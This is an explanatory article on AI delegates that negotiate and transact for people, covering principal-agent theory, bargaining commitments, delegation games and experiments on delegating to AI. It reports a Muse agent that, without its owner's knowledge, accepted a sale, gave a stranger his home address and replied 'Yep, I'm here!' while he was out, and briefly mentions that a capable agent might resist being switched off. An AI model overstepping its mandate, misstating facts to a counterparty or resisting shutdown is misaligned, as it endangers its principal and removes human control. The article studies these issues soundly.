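# AI delegates that negotiate and transact for people

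## What an AI delegate is and how a delegated negotiation works

An AI delegate is an AI system that negotiates or transacts for a person or an organisation. It might haggle over the price of a used car, ring a phone company to ask for a lower bill, or settle delivery terms with a supplier. People have long handed such work to estate agents, brokers and lawyers, and much of what economists and lawyers know about these human representatives also applies to AI delegates.

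A delegated negotiation involves the delegate and three other parties. The principal is the person or organisation the delegate acts for. The counterparty is the person or firm on the other side of the negotiation, or a delegate working for one of them. The provider is the company that supplies the model or service the delegate runs on. If a car owner asks Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, to sell the car, the owner is the principal, Muse is the delegate, the would-be buyer is the counterparty and Meta is the provider. Meta has no stake in the car, but it writes some of the rules that Muse follows.

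Most current delegates are language-model agents. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to produce more text, such as a reply to a message. As Sataua (2026) explains in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, an agent uses the same kind of model as a chatbot but runs it in a loop. The model writes an action, such as sending an email or opening a web page. Ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model then rereads all of the text and picks the next action.

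Instructions also reach the model as text. The provider's standing rules usually come first, then the principal's request, then the counterparty's messages as the bargaining goes on. The model reads all of it together. It has learned in training, though imperfectly, to follow the principal's instructions and only consider the counterparty's messages.

### A car sale in numbers

Suppose a seller will take no less than $12,000 for a used car, because a dealer has offered that much. A buyer will pay up to $14,000, the price of a similar car across town. Each figure is a reservation value, the worst terms a party would accept rather than walk away. Any price between the two is in the bargaining range and leaves both people better off than no deal.

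At a price of *p* dollars, the seller gains *p* − 12,000 and the buyer gains 14,000 − *p*. The two gains always add up to $2,000, the surplus that the deal creates. Each party's gain is also called its surplus. An even split puts the price at $13,000. If the seller's delegate settles for $12,300, it sells the car but gets only $300 of the $2,000, so counting closed deals is a poor way to judge a delegate.

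Sometimes the right result is no deal. If the buyer would pay no more than $11,500, no price suits both sides, and a seller's delegate that agreed to $11,400 would leave its principal $600 worse off than taking the dealer's offer. Reservation values can also change during a negotiation. If the dealer raises the offer to $12,800 halfway through, a delegate still using the old figure might accept $12,500.

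Normally neither side knows the other's reservation value, and each would profit from learning it. A buyer who discovers that the seller will accept as little as $12,000 can offer $12,050 and refuse to go higher.

The two sides can negotiate over more than price. Suppose the seller also has a set of winter tyres worth $100 to the seller and $400 to the buyer. Including the tyres adds $300 to the surplus, whatever price the two sides agree on, but a delegate that negotiates only on price will miss this gain.

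### From briefing to report

Both sides of the car sale could use a delegate. The principal starts by briefing the delegate on its mandate: the goals, the limits, what to keep secret and which steps need approval. The seller might tell the delegate to sell by the end of the month, accept nothing under $12,000, keep that figure private and check with the seller before agreeing. Pine AI, a service that negotiates household bills, has customers describe the problem in a chat, upload the bill or link an account, and then confirm the details. According to Pine AI's *How AI Agents Handle Bill Negotiation, Disputes, and Cancellations in 2026* (2026), the service then looks up the company's prices and promotions and what competitors charge before it makes the call.

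The delegates then exchange opening offers. The seller's delegate asks $14,500 and the buyer's delegate offers $11,800, each leaving room for concessions. The buyer's delegate points to worn brakes and goes up to $12,600. The seller's delegate produces the service records and comes down to $13,700. Every move also reveals information, since a delegate that makes quick, frequent price cuts gives the other side a reason to wait for the next one.

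Eventually the two meet at, say, $13,200, which gives the seller $1,200 of the surplus and the buyer $800. This seller's mandate requires the delegate to check with the seller before accepting. Another principal might have let it close the deal alone.

Payment is a separate step that often involves another company. Muse can pay through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. If a business does not accept Link, Stripe issues a single-use virtual card that covers only the approved purchase. For a car, someone still has to hand over the keys and sign the papers.

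Finally, the delegate reports the result to its principal. If the report gives only the sale price of $13,200, the seller learns little about how good the deal was, because the seller doesn't know that the buyer would have paid $14,000. A record of both sides' offers is more informative, but it still doesn't show the most the buyer would have paid.

### From fixed protocols to ordinary language

*Kasbah* (Chavez and Maes, 1996) describes a simple early form of delegated negotiation, a web marketplace built at the MIT Media Lab where people created programs to buy and sell for them. A seller filled in a form with a desired price, a lowest acceptable price and a date to sell by, and could require approval before any deal became final. The programs used no AI. They could query each other only about the item, its current price, and whether the other would accept a given offer. A selling program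 started at the desired price and lowered it to the lowest acceptable price by the deadline, along a curve the user picked.

The choice of curve mattered. In the car example, the seller's program could start at $15,000 and fall to $12,000 over ten days, while the buyer's starts at $11,000 and rises to $14,000.

| Seller's curve | Buyer's curve | Price at which they meet | Days until they meet |
|---|---|---|---|
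| Steady | Steady | $13,000 | 6.7 |
| Slow at first (cubic) | Steady | about $13,420 | 8.1 |
| Slow at first (cubic) | Slow at first (cubic) | $13,000 | 8.7 |

A patient seller gains about $420 from an impatient buyer. When both are patient, the price returns to $13,000, and the only change is a two-day delay.

In *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues describe how the Media Lab tested the system on 171 conference guests on 30 October 1996. Each guest received three objects and 50 units of play money, which they could put towards wine at 70 units a bottle. Their programs traded watches, mugs and boxes of chocolates for six hours. Accepting an offer bound both sides, and owners learned by pager who had bought what and for how much. The team had simplified the programs after early tests suggested that people disliked delegating to something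 whose behaviour they could not predict. They concluded that users' comfort might limit such programs more than the technology would.

From 2010, researchers tested cleverer strategies in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, where programs negotiated deals with several terms with one another by exchanging offers on a simulation platform called Genius. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, 2010–2015*, by Baarslag, Aydoğan and colleagues, reviews the first six years and examines which designs did well across many kinds of negotiation. One challenge it leaves open is building agents that can inform and argue as well as make offers.

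Language models can do that, so a delegate can now mention the worn brakes, ask why the owner is selling, or answer an objection nobody planned for. The other side also no longer needs compatible software. A Kasbah program could deal only with programs that supported the same few messages, but a language-model delegate can write to a private seller or telephone a call centre.

Kasbah's selling programs had two safeguards that a language model lacks by default. A program could not go below its owner's limit, because the code that calculated the price stopped there. No one could talk it into revealing the limit early, because the protocol had no message for that question. If a principal merely tells a language model "nothing under $12,000, and keep that to yourself", both safeguards depend on the model following the instruction. Developers can restore the first by having ordinary software block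 any acceptance below the limit. The second is harder to restore, because a model can reveal a secret in any number of phrasings.

### What is in use in late 2026

Some products bargain, while others only buy at a price the seller has already set. Companies describe both as shopping or acting on the customer's behalf, so it helps to ask whether anything the delegate writes or says could change the terms. If a dealer sells the car at a fixed $13,500, the buyer can only accept a surplus of $500 or decline to buy. A delegate can't negotiate that price, but it can still help by finding a cheaper dealer or waiting for a sale.

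Pine AI, a clear example of a product that bargains, offers to negotiate internet, mobile and utility bills, cancel subscriptions, pursue refunds and file complaints by phone and email. A bill has a bargaining range just as a car does. A customer who could switch to a rival for $65 a month has a reservation value of about $65, and if the current company would accept as little as $55 to keep the account, the two sides have $10 a month to divide. Pine doesn't charge for a bill negotiation that saves nothing, and it advertises a success rate of 93%. That rate doesn't measure the size of the savings, so in this example a new bill of $64 and one of $56 could both count as successes.

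*Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* (Kern, 2026) describes CarEdge, a specialised service for car buyers, as combining pricing data with automated negotiation. Firms also use delegates to negotiate with their suppliers. The *Pine AI* entry on BetaList, a site that lists start-ups, includes renegotiating contracts among the jobs Pine will do for companies.

The calling and buying features that Google announced for American shoppers in November 2025 mostly fall outside the definition of an AI delegate. One phones local shops to ask about stock and prices. The other buys an item if the shop lowers its price to a figure the shopper chose and the shopper then confirms the purchase.

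Muse does both kinds of work. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), which announced its American launch in September, says it can negotiate for users, and gives "selling a car for more" and lowering a bill as examples. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse has a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Le Recul's French article *Meta Muse* (2026) gives an estimate of 3.4 million downloads by the end of September and cites a Reuters finding that people made some of Muse's calls. A principal may therefore not realise that a person is making the call.

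Much of what Muse does is shopping rather than bargaining. In October, Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users* that it would soon place orders at online stores that use Shopify, which usually sell at listed prices. According to figures from the security company HUMAN, cited by Mousicos (2026) in *Agentic AI*, Muse makes 72% of daily AI-agent requests, and 84% of the requests go to product and search pages. Web traffic would not include haggling by telephone, and some retailers, including Amazon, block Muse, but the figures suggest that most of the online work is looking things up. There is less public evidence on how well Muse negotiates, and Meta's promise of a better price for a car is so far unproven.

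Meta says that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. This check is Meta's main safeguard, though Meta says Muse also keeps a full record of what it has done and plans to do. When Muse launched in Britain in November, GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reported that every purchase needs its own approval, even at a store the user has already connected.

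Approval at the checkout protects a buyer better than a seller. In September, for example, Matt Robb of Toronto let Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed a deal, gave the buyer his home address, and answered "Yep, I'm here!" when the buyer arrived, Sataua reports. Robb was out at the time. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that he had switched on a standing setting that let Muse reply to Marketplace messages, but had expected it to ask again before arranging a visit. In practice, the setting also let Muse accept an offer and invite a stranger to his home.

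## Deciding whether to delegate: what principal-agent theory predicts

Robb's keyboard sale is an example of a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) and the two differ in what they want or know. The agent can be a person, a firm or a program. The choice of agent matters to the principal because the agent may do something the principal would not have chosen, and because the choice can change how the counterparty behaves. For example, a buyer who knows that the seller's agent can't lower the price has no reason to wait for a cut.

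### Hidden action and hidden information

Suppose the car seller hires a human broker on a 10% commission, and a buyer offers $12,500. Another week of phone calls would raise the offer to $13,000. The extra $500 is worth $450 to the seller but only $50 to the broker. A broker who would pay $50 to avoid a week of calls will therefore recommend taking the first offer.

In *The Economics of Agency*, Arrow (1984) calls this hidden action. The seller can't see how hard the broker tried, and can't work it out from the price, because luck affects the price too. Arrow's other category is hidden information, where the agent has observed something the principal hasn't. If the broker knows that this model has become scarce and the seller doesn't, the seller could listen to every call and still not know whether $12,500 was a good price. Arrow's standard example is the doctor. Patients consult doctors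 because doctors know more than they do, so they can't check how diligent the doctor is.

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out the best contract when effort is hidden. The agent chooses an effort *a*, which is unpleasant. Effort and luck together produce an outcome *x*, and the principal, who sees only *x*, pays the agent *s(x)*. A flat fee would protect the agent from bad luck but give no reason to work. Pay that follows the outcome gives a reason to work but makes the agent bear risk. For a principal who doesn't mind risk, the best compromise satisfies

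1 / U′(s(x)) = λ + μ · fₐ(x, a) / f(x, a)

Here U′ is the value to the agent of one more dollar, f is the likelihood of outcome *x* at effort *a*, and fₐ is the change in that likelihood as effort rises. The constant λ sets the general level of pay, and μ sets the strength of the incentive. The agent therefore earns more after outcomes that hard work makes more likely than after outcomes it makes less likely.

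In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run. An owner who can see the effort pays a flat fee and gets an effort of 1. When the owner sees only the running time, pay has to rise with the running time, and effort falls to one half. Holmstrom also proved that any further information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off if they write it into the contract. Someone selling through a broker should therefore want to know how many buyers the broker called as well as the final price.

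The result depends on effort being unpleasant, and a language model doesn't get tired of haggling. But if its provider charges a flat monthly subscription, each further round of messages adds to the provider's computing bill and brings in no revenue, so the provider has much the same reason as the broker to settle early. It could train the delegate to do so or put this in the delegate's standing rules, and the principal would have trouble noticing. Hidden information is also still a problem, since a delegate may have read forty listings that the seller has never seen.

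### Instructions that cannot cover everything

A delegate with no aims of its own can still fail because its instructions leave something out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the goals that developers give AI systems with the contracts that people write. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every situation. Nobody writes one, because people can't foresee every situation, drafting takes time, and a court could not check some of the terms. Sometimes the parties also leave a gap on purpose, to settle once they know more.

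Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room. When a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because law and custom supply the missing term and breaking the vase would lead to a bill or a bad reputation. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. They conclude that AI systems will need some way to consult the same outside norms.

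Language models have narrowed this gap since 2018. They have learned much about custom from text, and one that understood the scene would probably spare the vase. They have more trouble when general custom doesn't settle what to do. Robb expected Muse to ask before arranging a visit, but some sellers would have been happy for a stranger to come to the house that afternoon, so the right choice depended on what Robb wanted.

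Rewarding only what is easy to measure can make matters worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research on car repair shops that pay mechanics for each completed repair, which encourages them to recommend repairs that customers don't need. Telling a delegate to get the highest price for a used car is similar. Price is easy to measure, but the seller may also want the delegate to describe the brakes honestly and find a buyer who turns up with the money. If developers have trained the delegate hard on price, it may do worse on both.

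### Which remedies work on software

Employers manage human agents through pay, monitoring and the threat of dismissal or a bad reputation. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) argues that these methods work poorly on AI agents.

The argument is strong on pay. A commission works because the broker wants money, and its purest form is to sell the agent the whole project. The dealer's $12,000 offer does this. A dealer who owns the car keeps every extra dollar from the resale, and so will haggle for it. Money does not motivate a language model in this way. Developers could try to train a delegate to value its own funds, but Kolt quotes Matthew Oliver's warning that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve. Kolt adds that pay addresses motivation, whereas AI agents often fail through incompetence, as when a customer-service program misstates company policy in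 an unfamiliar case.

Pay can still influence the provider. Under Pine AI's no-saving, no-fee terms, for example, the company loses revenue when its delegate fails.

People can still dismiss a bad delegate when it is an AI, but the threat of dismissal doesn't make it try harder. Kolt points out that a business may find it expensive to switch off an agent it relies on, and that a sufficiently capable agent might resist. Neither is much of an obstacle for someone selling one car. Reputation doesn't deter a model either, though it matters to the company behind it. For customers, reputation may even be a better guide to software than to people. One good broker is weak evidence about the next broker at the same firm, but everyone who uses the same version of a delegate gets the same model, at least until the provider updates it.

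Monitoring carries over best to AI delegates, although Kolt has doubts about that too. AI agents can act faster and on a larger scale than people can follow, and people may be poor judges of a system they use because it outperforms them. Monitoring the agents with other AI systems helps with speed, but those systems can have the same faults. These objections matter most for a firm with thousands of negotiations running at once. A person selling one car can read the entire exchange in a few minutes, while few human brokers would let a client listen to every call. The transcript shows whether the agent lied about the brakes or revealed the seller's lowest acceptable price, but it is much less useful for judging whether a tougher reply would have earned another $300.

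The principal weighs the benefits of delegating against agency costs, which are the losses when the delegate departs from the principal's wishes plus the time and money spent instructing and checking it. Suppose a seller would get $12,800 after eight hours of haggling, while a delegate would get $12,700 after the seller spent one hour briefing and checking it. Delegating would save the seller seven hours and lose $100, so it is worthwhile if the seller values an hour at more than about $14. In practice, it is hard to predict what price the delegate would get.

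### A delegate as a commitment

The delegate discussed so far is at best as good as a skilled and tireless principal. But Schelling (1956) explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a representative can do better than the principal could, because a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede.

Schelling imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000, and shows the bet to the seller. Paying more than $16,000 would now be a bad deal for the buyer, so the seller can only accept that price or lose the sale. A bargaining agent can serve the same purpose. If a board of directors authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000 and can't meet again for months, the agent has no power to go higher, and the seller gains nothing by arguing. Schelling also noted that an agent may have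 its own reasons to stand firm. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a motorist can, because it has to protect its reputation for later claims.

In the car example, suppose the buyer can see that the seller's delegate cannot go below $13,500. The buyer, who would pay $14,000, still gains $500 by agreeing and nothing by refusing, so the price is $13,500 and the seller takes $1,500 of the $2,000 surplus. But if the buyer's delegate also cannot go above $12,500, no price satisfies both. The seller goes to the dealer, the buyer goes across town, and the $2,000 is lost. Schelling described the same danger for two people who bargain by post, each of whom may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives.

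A seller who commits to a price can also lose the sale by misjudging the buyer's limit. Suppose the seller knows only that the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $12,000 and $15,000. A fixed price *p* then has a (15,000 − *p*)/3,000 chance of selling the car, and a sale earns the seller *p* − 12,000. The best price is $13,500, which earns $1,500 half the time, or $750 on average. Haggling that always ended in an even split would also earn the seller $750 on average, so committing gains this seller nothing, and it cuts the buyer's average gain from $750 to $375. Committing makes more sense for a seller who has good evidence of the buyer's limit or expects to haggle badly.

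### When rivals commit too

Competing firms can use their managers in a similar way. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied owners who set their managers' incentives and then let the managers compete. In a simple version, two firms sell the same product at a price P = a − Q, where Q is their combined output. Each unit costs *c* to make, and a − c = 30. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, each unit sells for 30 − q₁ − q₂ more than it costs to make.

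A firm that maximises profit chooses q₁ = (30 − q₂)/2. When both firms do so, each makes 10 units and earns 10 per unit, for a profit of 100 each.

Now suppose the first owner hires a manager and bases the manager's pay partly on sales revenue instead of on profit alone. The manager then gives less weight to costs, acting as if each unit cost *d* less than it does, and produces (30 + d − q₂)/2. The rival knows this and produces less. Output settles at q₁ = 10 + 2d/3 and q₂ = 10 − d/3, with a margin of 10 − d/3 on each unit. The first firm's true profit, (10 + 2d/3)(10 − d/3), is highest at d = 7.5, where it earns 112.5 and its rival earns 56.25. The manager earns more for the owner by pursuing a goal other than the owner's profit, because the rival responds by cutting its output.

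The rival can do the same. The first owner's best choice is d₁ = (30 − d₂)/4, and the second owner's is d₂ = (30 − d₁)/4. Each choice is the best response to the other when both equal 6.

| Who delegates with a sales incentive | Output | Margin per unit | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 10 and 10 | 10 | 100 and 100 |
| First firm only | 15 and 7.5 | 7.5 | 112.5 and 56.25 |
| Both firms | 12 and 12 | 6 | 72 and 72 |

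Both owners now earn less than they would without delegation, but neither can gain by stopping alone. An owner who went back to rewarding only profit, while the rival kept its sales incentive of 6, would earn 64 instead of 72. Customers benefit because they get more goods at a lower price.

The result reverses when firms selling somewhat different products compete by setting prices. A rival usually answers a higher price by raising its own, so Fershtman and Judd found that owners would discourage their managers from chasing sales. This raises prices, and both firms earn more at their customers' expense. Whether a tough delegate helps therefore depends on whether the other side will back down or become tougher.

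### Why the other side must see the instructions

In Fershtman and Judd's model, each manager knows how the rival's manager is paid. They defend this assumption by arguing that firms rarely change such contracts and that rivals learn about them over time. The advantage disappears if the contract is secret, because the rival won't cut its output in response to instructions it can't see. Suppose the rival makes its usual 10 units. If the first firm's owner secretly orders 15, the margin falls to 5 per unit and the firm earns 75, when making 10 would have earned 100.

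Showing the rival the instructions doesn't help if the first owner can still change them. If the rival believed an announcement of 15 units and cut its own output to 7.5, the first owner would then do best to produce 11.25, for a profit of about 126.6. A rival that foresees this switch will ignore the announcement.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that unobservable contracts can't commit the principal if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary incentive problem and that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Those conditions usually fail in practice, and Katz showed that terms meant only to motivate the agent or share risk may then also commit the agent in dealings with others.

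When the other side can see the contracts, delegates can support a wide range of outcomes, even in a game played only once. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites *Observable Contracts*, by Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), among the research showing this. Some of these outcomes are cooperative. In the example above, two firms that made 7.5 units each would earn 112.5 each, though their customers would pay a monopoly price.

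Most AI delegates today are closer to the secret case. A delegate's instructions are private text, and its principal can rewrite them in seconds for free. If the seller's delegate writes "I'm not authorised to go below $13,500", the buyer has little reason to believe it, because a seller willing to take $12,000 would want to send the same message. Showing the buyer the instructions proves only what they were at that moment. If the buyer offers $13,200 and starts to leave, a seller who would take $12,000 gains $1,200 by changing the limit and accepting. Schelling's board of directors was useful because it couldn't meet to change its agent's instructions, but the owner of a delegate on a phone is nearly always available, and the buyer can tell the delegate to ask for a new limit.

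A principal who wants a real commitment needs help from someone else. A marketplace could hold the seller's minimum, refuse to change it before a set date and confirm this to buyers. A large dealer that offers thousands of customers the same fixed price can rely on its reputation instead, since one known exception would invite everyone to ask for another. The provider's own rules might also commit a delegate, much as Katz's ordinary contract terms do, because one user can't rewrite them and counterparties can learn them by meeting the same delegate repeatedly. Known rules can also hurt the principal, since every counterparty will refuse three times if a popular delegate is known to give way after three refusals.

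### Loyal delegates and bad results

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) combines the problems of agency and strategy in one model. Each principal hands all decisions to one delegate, and the delegates then play a game with each other. Each outcome has two sets of payoffs, one for what the delegates are pursuing and one for what the principals receive. The model has four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

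| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How closely a delegate's preferences match its principal's: 1 if identical, 0 if opposite |
| Individual capability | How near a delegate comes to its best available payoff, given what the others do |
| Collective alignment | How closely the delegates' preferences match one another's |
| Collective capability | How much of the gap between the worst stable outcome and the best total the delegates manage to close |

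The individual measures describe control, or how well each delegate serves its own principal, and the collective measures describe cooperation between delegates. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four measures are independent, meaning any one can take any value while the others stay the same, so even perfect control doesn't guarantee any level of cooperation.

The car sale illustrates this. Suppose each delegate either bargains openly or exaggerates its limit. If both bargain openly, they split the $2,000 surplus. If only one exaggerates, it gets most of the surplus, though a few deals fall through. If both exaggerate, half of their negotiations collapse. The average gains might be as follows.

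| | Buyer's delegate is open | Buyer's delegate exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller's delegate is open** | Seller $1,000, buyer $1,000 | Seller $400, buyer $1,500 |
| **Seller's delegate exaggerates** | Seller $1,500, buyer $400 | Seller $500, buyer $500 |

The buyer's delegate and the seller's delegate each earn more for their principals by exaggerating, whatever the other does. Two perfectly loyal and competent delegates will therefore both exaggerate, and each principal will get $500 when both could have had $1,000. More loyalty or skill at serving one principal won't help, because each delegate is already making the best move for its principal.

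The loss can be far larger. For example, the payoffs could be $1,000 each if both sides are open, $1 each if both exaggerate, and, if only one exaggerates, $1,001 for that side and nothing for the other. Each side still does better by exaggerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with $1 instead of $1,000. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can be arbitrarily close to the full range of possible payoffs, even when the game has only one stable outcome and every delegate serves its principal perfectly.

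Giving the delegates similar preferences doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose two delegates each name a sum between $2 and $100. Each principal receives the lower sum, and if the sums differ, the principal whose delegate named more pays the other $2. Both sides would much rather end up near $100 than near $2. But if one delegate names $100, the other does better by naming $99 than by matching it. Naming $98 is then better than matching $99, and the same reasoning leads down to $2. Sourbut and colleagues prove that this problem can occur even as collective alignment approaches 1.

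That leaves collective capability, meaning anything that helps delegates reach a better joint result, such as binding promises or a trusted way to exchange information. In the car example, the delegates could stop exaggerating if a marketplace could privately verify both limits and then proposed the midpoint. Even delegates with perfect individual and collective capability, each sharing its own principal's preferences exactly, may not produce the largest total gain for the principals. They may weigh one principal's gains more heavily than the other's, and then the only guarantee is that no other result would be better for one principal without being worse for the other.

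Sourbut and colleagues also ran simulations on randomly generated games, changing one measure at a time and keeping the others at 0.9. The principals' average payoff rose with each measure, and in small games alignment mattered more than capability. The games were payoff tables with no conversation, so the simulations offer little guidance on how large these effects would be between language models. In further simulations, alignment was much easier to estimate from past results than capability, because judging capability requires knowing what else the delegates could have achieved.

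## Deciding how much to hand over: experiments with people who delegate

A car seller can hand over only part of the work of negotiating, although the theory so far has treated delegation as all or nothing. An AI system could suggest each reply, comment on replies the seller has drafted, or conduct the whole negotiation. Experiments suggest that the choice affects what people earn and how they treat the other side, and that people don't always prefer the kind of help that earns them the most.

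### A trading game with three kinds of help

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played an online trading game in 81 groups of three. Each player holds chips of several colours. A blue chip might be worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, and players don't know each other's values. On each turn one player proposes a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, the software picks one at random to make the trade. After nine turns, players keep whatever value they have gained.

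Trading a blue chip from the first player to the second creates 70 cents of surplus, much as including the winter tyres created surplus in the car sale. The game therefore mostly rewards finding good trades rather than haggling over a fixed surplus.

Each group played three games, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash offered a different kind of help in each. As an adviser, it recommended a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had already drafted. As a delegate, it made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. Players could turn down the help on any turn, and nobody could see whether the others were using AI. The instructions didn't mention that the model was better at the game than most people.

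| Kind of help | Players who would choose it again | Share of offers made with AI | Combined gain per trade | Change in group surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | 55% | $2.94 | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | 43% | $2.82 | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | 49% | $3.20 | +8.4 points |

The last column compares groups that had each kind of help with groups that had no AI. The groups without AI reached 53.7% of the largest possible surplus. The remaining 21% of players wanted no AI.

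Players liked the adviser best, but groups earned the most when they had access to a delegate. The evidence that they earned more than groups without AI is only suggestive. If delegates made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time. Zhu and colleagues tested three kinds of help, and the standard correction for the extra chances of a fluke raised this figure to 10%, above the usual 5% cut-off. The groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment. The gain is surprisingly large, too, because it implies that groups with delegates reached about 62% of the maximum while making half of their offers by hand, whereas groups made up entirely of AI players reached only 59.5% in simulations. The margins of error are wide enough to explain that difference.

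Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to the absence of a "human filter". The model proposed larger and more profitable trades than people did, but people often weakened or ignored its suggestions. Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 31% changed their offer after hearing from the coach, and when deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they stuck with their own view 96% of the time.

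This can't be the whole explanation, because accepted trades that began with the adviser created $3.20 on average, nearly as much as the delegate's $3.29. The gap was bigger for offers that players made without any AI, which created $2.68 in adviser games and $3.11 in delegate games. The delegate's offers may have encouraged other players to propose better trades, but the adviser's offers, which were about as good, had no such effect. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that skilled bargainers may have chosen to play by hand when the alternative was giving up control. The model also took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left players less time to consider what the adviser or coach had written.

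There is even weaker evidence that a delegate increases the principal's own share, which matters more to the principal than the group's total. Zhu and colleagues estimate that using the delegate raised a player's own surplus by about 4 points, but this gain could easily be due to chance. In the same games, players who made all their offers by hand earned slightly more than those who used the delegate. Much of the benefit of a good delegate may therefore go to the people it trades with.

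Many players who preferred the adviser mentioned control. Zhu and colleagues see this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a system that outperforms people unless they can adjust its output. But the players didn't know the model was better than they were, so it was reasonable for them to want to check its work.

### Similar totals, different bargaining

The trading game comes from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), in which 216 people played it without help. The researchers then gave the same starting chips to groups of AI players. Some ran on GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, both released in 2024, and others were Bayesian programs written for the game, which estimated the other players' values from the offers those players accepted and refused.

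In the version with three colours, people captured 59% of the possible surplus and GPT-4o captured 62%, but they bargained differently. People usually proposed swapping roughly equal numbers of chips, which looked fair. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes at a loss, and the other players readily accepted. The Bayesian programs asked for more than they gave. The other players often refused, but these programs still did best, capturing 74% to 80% of the possible surplus across the versions of the game.

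Each kind of player met only its own kind, so the language models benefited from each other's generosity. Someone selling a car can't count on a generous buyer, and a delegate that does well against copies of itself may do badly against a tougher buyer.

Newer models may be less generous. The instructions people give their delegates also affect the results. Qian and colleagues cite an experiment in which results varied more when people wrote prompts for delegates than when they bargained in person.

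### Fairer offers and more refusals

Giving instructions in advance can change what people ask for. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) studied this in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, using simple agents that followed their principals' decisions exactly. Three of their four experiments used games with a single offer and no negotiation. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a prize, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. The impunity game is similar, except that the proposer keeps their share even if the other player refuses.

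In the first experiment, 197 people divided 20 lottery tickets. Those who instructed an agent offered 7.2 tickets on average, and those who played directly offered 6.4. In the second, 198 people received an offer of only two or three tickets. People who played directly accepted 62% of the time, compared with 39% for those who had instructed an agent.

The third experiment, with 300 people, showed that the effect didn't depend on having an agent. Some participants played for themselves but wrote down in advance how they would answer every possible offer. They accepted 46% of the unfair offers, compared with 45% for those using an agent and 60% for those playing directly. De Melo and colleagues think that considering all the possible offers at once leads people to rely on general ideas of fairness.

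The fourth was a real negotiation. Ninety-six people tried to sell mobile phones, bargaining over price, warranty and financing. They didn't know that the buyer was following a script of low offers and tiny concessions. Some bargained directly, while others trained an agent by showing it how they would answer sample offers. Only 23% of the sellers with agents reached a deal, compared with 44% of those who bargained directly. In the last round, sellers with agents still demanded 484 of a possible 760 points on average, while those bargaining directly had come down to 307.

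These sellers were standing up to an unfair buyer, but they earned nothing without a deal, and even a bad deal would have earned them something. A car seller could make the same mistake by telling a delegate to refuse anything under $12,800 because a lower price seems insulting. If the best buyer will pay at most $12,500 and the dealer pays $12,000, that instruction costs the seller $500.

USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) describes five later experiments by the same researchers, with a total of 1,225 volunteers. Most of them involved self-driving cars in a social dilemma, where each person gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. Again, none involved negotiation. People cooperated more when they programmed a car than when they drove it themselves. In the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming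 autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*, Gratch says the team had expected the opposite, because earlier research on human intermediaries had suggested it would happen. The effect also appeared in an abstract version without cars, according to Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*.

### More dishonesty

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found a less welcome effect in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In their main task, which was not a negotiation, participants saw ten die rolls and reported the results. They earned one cent for reporting a one, rising to six cents for a six, so they could earn more by lying. The first study had 597 participants, and a second, with 801, gave very similar results.

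When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

| How people gave instructions | Share who asked for honest reports |
|---|---|
| Writing a rule for each roll, such as "if it shows 3, report 3" | about 75% |
| Choosing example data to train the machine on | about 50% |
| Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

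Köbis and colleagues argue that the dial made cheating easier because people could ask for profit without spelling out a lie.

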